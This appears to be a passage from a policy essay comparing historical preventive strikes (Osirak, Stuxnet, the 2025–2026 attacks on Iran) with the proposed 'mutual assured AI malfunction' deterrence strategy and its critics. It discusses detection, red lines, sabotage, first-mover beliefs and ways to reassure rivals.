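In the late 1970s France began building Iraq a research reactor, Osirak, near Baghdad. Israeli leaders feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for a bomb. On 7 June 1981, before the reactor had started up, Israeli aircraft destroyed it, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French technician. The UN Security Council condemned the raid unanimously. Iraq was already at war with Iran and did not retaliate. It fired about 40 missiles at Israel in 1991, but mainly to draw Israel into the Gulf War and split the coalition of Western and Arab states fighting Iraq.

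France never rebuilt the reactor, so the raid closed Iraq's most obvious route to plutonium. But it probably sped up Iraq's work on a bomb. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that Iraqi scientists had been drifting towards a weapon without a firm order to build one. Osirak was also a poor place to make plutonium in secret, because French technicians and international inspectors would probably have noticed. Within months of the raid, Saddam Hussein freed the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar from detention to run a secret programme to enrich uranium. By a common estimate, its staff grew from about 400 to 7,000 over the next decade. Foreign intelligence agencies missed most of this work, and inspectors discovered the programme's full size only after the 1991 war.

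Defenders of the raid reply that Saddam already wanted a bomb, and that he would have been more dangerous with a working reactor when he invaded Kuwait in 1990. They may be right. But Iraq's lack of a bomb in 1991 is weak evidence that the raid delayed one, since the serious effort to build it seems to have begun after the raid.

### Stuxnet, 2009–2010

Stuxnet was a malicious program that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The United States and Israel almost certainly created it, though neither has officially admitted it. The plant used centrifuges, tall cylinders that spin very fast to separate light uranium atoms from heavier ones. Stuxnet made some of them spin too fast for 15 minutes and, weeks later, slowed them almost to a stop. Meanwhile, it showed the operators recordings of normal readings, so they had no obvious reason to suspect an attack.

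The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that Stuxnet broke about 1,000 of the plant's 9,000 centrifuges. American officials told the journalist David Sanger that it had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka, who studied inspectors' records, found in 2013 that Iran's output of enriched uranium had kept growing, and concluded that the attack had done little lasting harm. Her conclusion is more convincing, because the officials had an interest in calling the operation a success.

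Stuxnet also spread far beyond Natanz and infected about 100,000 computers, which is how security researchers found it in June 2010. Iran did not respond with military force. Between 2011 and 2013, hackers linked to Iran disrupted the websites of American banks. In August 2012, an attack that American officials blamed on Iran wiped about 30,000 computers at the Saudi oil company Aramco. Western sanctions had given Iran another motive, so these attacks may not have been revenge for Stuxnet.

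### The strikes on Iran, 2025–2026

By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. In March, American intelligence agencies had judged that Iran was not building a weapon. Israel attacked on 13 June, and the United States joined in on 22 June with its heaviest bunker-busting bombs. The 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's enrichment plants except one at Isfahan, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

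A leaked early Pentagon assessment put the delay at a few months. A Pentagon spokesman later put it at up to two years. Iran fired more than 500 missiles at Israel, killing about 30 people. It also attacked an American base in Qatar after giving warning, and nobody died there.

On 28 February 2026, eight months after the ceasefire, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. They gave many reasons besides the nuclear programme, including Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups abroad. The targets again included nuclear sites, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. This time the war drew in Iran's allies in Lebanon and Yemen and several Gulf states, and caused a crisis over the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for oil tankers. That crisis was still going on in early December.

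Nobody outside Iran can say how far the second round of strikes set back the programme, because inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, have not returned to the bombed sites. The agency does not know exactly where the surviving Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026). The newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) reported that the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said in November that the agency did not know where Iran's nuclear material was. Iran says talks on monitoring cannot proceed while it faces military threats, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

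| Attack | Damage | Delay | Retaliation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Osirak, 1981 | One reactor | Ended one route to a bomb; probably sped up the programme as a whole | None at the time |
| Stuxnet, 2009–2010 | About 1,000 centrifuges | Up to two years according to American officials; little according to Barzashka | Possibly cyberattacks on banks and Aramco |
| Iran, June 2025 | Most enrichment plants | Estimates from a few months to two years | Missiles at Israel and an American base |
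| Iran, from February 2026 | Nuclear sites hit again | Unknown | A regional war |

Preventive strikes do not always backfire. Israel destroyed a reactor in Syria in 2007, and Syria neither retaliated nor rebuilt it. But the strikes on Iraq and Iran also left the attackers knowing less about those programmes, because Iraq moved its work out of inspectors' sight and Iran stopped letting inspectors in.

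### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The best-known proposal for applying such threats to AI is in *Superintelligence Strategy*, by an AI safety researcher, a former head of Google and the founder of the data company Scale AI (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). They argue that a state should fear a rival on the way to superintelligence, because the rival could lose control of its AI and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else. They conclude that a threatened state will sabotage the project, and that a rival that expects sabotage will not try. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate of the Cold War. They think MAIM already describes the relationship between the leading AI powers.

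The argument has four steps:

1. **Detection.** Spies learn what a rival's laboratories are doing, for example by breaking into researchers' phones or office chat.
2. **A red line.** Officials decide that a project is a bid for dominance and not an ordinary commercial one. The clearest warning sign would be what Hendrycks and colleagues call an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human help.
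3. **Sabotage.** The threatened state begins covertly, by corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. If that is not enough, it openly attacks data centres or their power stations with cyberweapons, then with missiles. As a last resort it threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.
4. **Restraint.** Each state knows that the others can do this, so none of them attempts a recursion.

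To show why a recursion, in which AI develops better AI, would be alarming, Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does research 100 times as fast as a person. Even if the copies made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year.

They doubt that a state could protect its project from attack. No defence can reliably stop hypersonic missiles from reaching a data centre above ground. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and it would still be vulnerable to insiders and hackers.

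Hendrycks and colleagues accept that governments would have to work to keep this arrangement stable. They recommend that states explain in advance which actions would provoke which responses, build large data centres away from cities, and agree not to fortify them. The last idea follows the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences so that each remained vulnerable to the other. States could also use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. To protect a laboratory's secrets, an AI inspector might examine its code and report only whether the laboratory was following the rules.

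### Whether the threat would work

Detection may be the hardest step. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND analyst Mazarr doubts that intelligence about a rival's AI could ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Mazarr fears that governments would watch each other with near-paranoia and might attack because of a misunderstanding.

Suppose a rival has 100 large AI projects, ten of which are real bids for superintelligence. Spies correctly flag nine of the ten, but also wrongly flag 18 of the other 90. A government that attacked every flagged project would hit twice as many harmless projects as dangerous ones. Inspections could reduce false alarms, but a state planning a real bid would have a strong reason to refuse inspections. A hidden project of the kind Steven Byrnes describes, with a few people and a few chips, might not be flagged at all.

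Hendrycks and colleagues can reply that ordinary espionage is often enough, because most AI companies are poorly protected. This is a good answer for a large company whose staff discuss their work online, but it is less convincing for a government project that expects spies, which is the kind of project MAIM most needs to deter.

The red line is also vague. Mazarr expects superintelligence to come from "a thousand incremental steps", with progress much faster in some fields than in others, so there may never be an obvious moment to attack. An intelligence recursion is a more precise line than superintelligence, but it could also happen gradually. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI coding agents are already crucial to AI engineering. A laboratory could let them do a little more each month without ever crossing an obvious line. Governments could agree on a clear line, such as a minimum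 amount of human control over the design of new models, but they would still need to check that laboratories were respecting it.

Another difficulty is that software is easy to copy. Bombing Osirak destroyed the only reactor of its kind in Iraq. Bombing a data centre destroys chips, but the company may have copies of its models elsewhere. Defenders of MAIM can answer that models need chips to run, and that a state attempting a recursion would need a great many. That is true today, so destroying enough chips would slow a project. But Mazarr says each country would have hundreds of targets, and that neither the United States nor China could hit them all without nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues add that better methods will probably one day let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Bombing the largest data centres would then achieve much less.

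Covert sabotage avoids some of these problems but creates others. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs often fail for ordinary reasons, which would help saboteurs hide. Hiding would also weaken their threat, because a state that blames bad luck for a failure has not learned that its rival will stop it. Engineers might also blame a rival for an accident, and their government might retaliate for an attack that never took place, as the United States did in 1964. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already damaged its systems. In Fearon's terms, the victim would overestimate its own strength, so both sides would be confident at once.

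The most serious objection to open attacks is that the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, unlike Iraq in 1981 and Iran in 2025. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either power going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and that leaders might do so again to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage.

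Two cases from the 1960s are closer to the AI race than Osirak is. Hendrycks and colleagues cite one, in which the United States made plans to cripple China's nuclear programme before it produced a bomb. The United States did not attack, and China tested a weapon in October 1964. In 1969 Soviet officials asked how the United States would react if they attacked China's nuclear sites, but the Soviet Union did not attack either. Both governments feared the consequences of attacking a large country, even one with few or no nuclear weapons.

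Mazarr also thinks the comparison with the Cold War is backwards. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because each side could still retaliate after a first strike, whereas MAIM relies on each side being ready to attack first. It might encourage a state to race faster and more secretly, because a state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked might be able to prevent the attack. Hendrycks and colleagues would answer that the threat is meant to stop the race from starting. For the threat to work, leaders would have to believe that a rival would notice in time and dare to act.

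### What leaders believe about being first

RAND's *Two Moonshots* exercise shows how beliefs about AI might influence such decisions. RAND ran it six times, in the same format as the Robot Insurgency exercise, with players advising the US president. In the first turn, players learned that China had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. At the prices Epoch AI gives, that would pay for about five one-gigawatt data centres. In the second turn, a leading American company announced that it had reached what it regarded as AGI and asked for direct government support.

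Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) found in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* that players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted more aggressive action. Their advice would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about AI's danger to humanity wanted to slow China's progress or speed up America's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing.

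Players chose their own beliefs, so the exercise does not prove that belief in a first-mover advantage causes aggression. Someone already hostile to China may find it easier to believe that China's success would be permanent. The exercise does show how much advice could depend on a technical question that no player could answer. Players wanted the government to be able to work out quickly whether AGI would give a durable advantage, and whether the claims from Beijing and the American company were true.

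Burdette and Demelash (2025), in the RAND study *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, considered three scenarios and concluded that the chance of a preventive war over AGI is low in absolute terms. They also found that a state would be more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one, whereas the usual worry is that a state falling behind will attack in desperation. A state with the only AGI might expect to win with few losses and might think it had little time before others caught up. A state without AGI would be attacking a stronger opponent for an uncertain benefit.

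If belief in very powerful AI makes attacks more likely, telling policymakers how much AI might change the world could be dangerous. The newsletter Import AI, discussing this research, raised the question of whether experts should still tell them, or say little and hope that the technology turns out to be stabilising. Saying little seems worse, because leaders are likely to hear about AGI anyway, perhaps from somebody who wants a war, and would then have less time to question what they heard.

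Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), argue that the reasons for racing to build superintelligence are also reasons not to race. If superintelligence would let its owner dominate the world, rivals have good reason to attack the leading project, and the project's builders have good reason to neglect safety. They conclude that states face a "trust dilemma", in which each would rather hold back if it could trust the other to do the same.

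The difference between this and an ordinary race is easy to show with invented payoffs.

| One state's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race, with no risk of disaster | 4 | 1 |
| Race, with a 40% risk of disaster worth 0 | 2.4 | 0.6 |

With no risk of disaster, racing is better whatever the rival does, so both states race and get 1 each, rather than the 3 each they would get if both held back. With a 40% risk, racing is better only if the rival races, so a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. Holding back becomes the better response to a rival that holds back once the risk passes 25%, because racing alone is then worth less than 3. The risk of sabotage could have the same effect as the risk of an accident, since it also makes racing less likely to succeed, but governments would have to believe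 it was real.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) reaches a more pessimistic result for a single encounter between the United States and China. In its model, each side does best by sabotaging the other, although both would gain more if they cooperated. Cooperation becomes possible once the model includes dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control. The paper and *The Manhattan Trap* therefore disagree mostly about how large leaders think the shared dangers are. Nobody can measure those dangers yet, so a government that wants to race can more easily assume they are small.

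### When the feared project belongs to a company

MAIM treats AI projects as if states ran them, but the American projects most likely to frighten China belong to private firms. A threat against a government may not influence a company's researchers. They might not know where Beijing's red line is, and officials in Washington might not know that the company had crossed it. The company might also care more about being first than its government cares about avoiding a crisis.

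A rival might still treat a private company's AI as American power, as Chinese military researchers did with AlphaGo. Patell and Guest point out that the government could also become more closely involved with a company later. In *Two Moonshots*, the American company invites this by asking Washington for help. Washington's help might speed up the American project and also give China a better reason to attack it.

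Private ownership would make an attack harder to justify, but a missile strike on a company's data centre in Indiana would still be an attack on the United States. The same building might run services for hospitals, banks and millions of ordinary users, who would also suffer. The attacker could hardly claim self-defence, since training a model is not an armed attack.

If a project is private rather than state-run, a rival state can complain to the company's government instead of attacking, and that government can stop the project without admitting that it had tried to dominate anybody. The US government showed in June 2026 that it could take two of Anthropic's models off the market within a day. But stopping secret research is harder than taking a product off sale, and a government would have to find out what the company was doing before it could answer the complaint honestly. It might also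 refuse to stop the project because it wanted the technology for itself.

### Reassuring a rival

Patell and Guest ask whether the United States could make a preventive attack less likely by convincing rivals that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them as independent states. Leaders and their aims can change, and a country's promise may mean little once AI has made that country far stronger.

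Simply spending money would not prove a government's good intentions. Suppose that a peaceful government values avoiding a preventive attack at 10, while one that secretly plans to dominate its rivals values it at 50 because it could then carry out its plan. Both will pay for a proof that costs less than 10, but only the aggressive government will pay for one that costs between 10 and 50.

A penalty that applies only to aggressors avoids this problem. If the government deposits assets worth more than 40 with a third party and loses them only if it attacks, a peaceful government loses nothing and an aggressor no longer gains by attacking. Patell and Guest suggest keeping large numbers of AI chips in a country over which the United States has little control. American companies could use the chips remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. Hendrycks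 and colleagues also want American AI to remain vulnerable, but through threats rather than by agreement. But AI might make the United States rich enough not to care about losing the chips, or strong enough to take them back.

| Measure | How it might reassure a rival | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diplomacy and officials with a record of restraint | Gives evidence of present intentions | Promises are cheap, and officials leave |
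| Rules requiring AI to respect other countries' sovereignty | Makes misuse harder and more visible | Developers can change the rules |
| Limits built into chips | Could prevent dangerous abilities | The technology may take years to develop |
| More oversight of secret weapons programmes by Congress | Makes a surprise attack harder to prepare | Could reveal that new weapons are coming |
| Weapons that can fire only in response to an attack | Rules out a first strike with those weapons | Speculative, and hard for a rival to verify |

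Patell and Guest also want Congress to take a larger part in decisions to use force. The Trump administration held that it did not need Congress's approval for the 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, though some members disagreed. New rules would need careful wording to cover automated first strikes. A 2014 bill would have required consultation before combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, which might exclude an automated strike because it could involve no soldiers and be over in an hour.

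None of these measures would be enough by itself if a rival were sure that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage and meant to use it. Patell and Guest think real governments will be much less certain. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would gain it if it is possible, and a 50% chance that the United States would then try to destroy the Chinese state. The overall chance of such an attempt is 12.5%. If American restraint reduced the last of the three figures to 20%, the overall chance would fall to 5%, which might be low enough for Chinese leaders to see a nuclear crisis as the greater risk.

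Mazarr similarly proposes that the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI projects, while each improves its intelligence capabilities, keeps up with the other's technology, and disperses and protects its data centres. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends that the United States concentrate on avoiding disaster on the way to AGI and making its AI industry harder to disrupt, whoever is ahead.

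Mazarr's plan to protect data centres conflicts directly with MAIM, because Hendrycks and colleagues fear that even a rumour of fortified data centres could convince a rival that someone was preparing a bid for dominance. His plan is safer if AI improves gradually, since protected data centres give leaders less reason to attack in a panic. If one country could suddenly gain a decisive advantage, the same protection would make its project harder to stop. A government would have to choose between the two plans before knowing which kind of progress to expect, and its rival would see the construction work either way.
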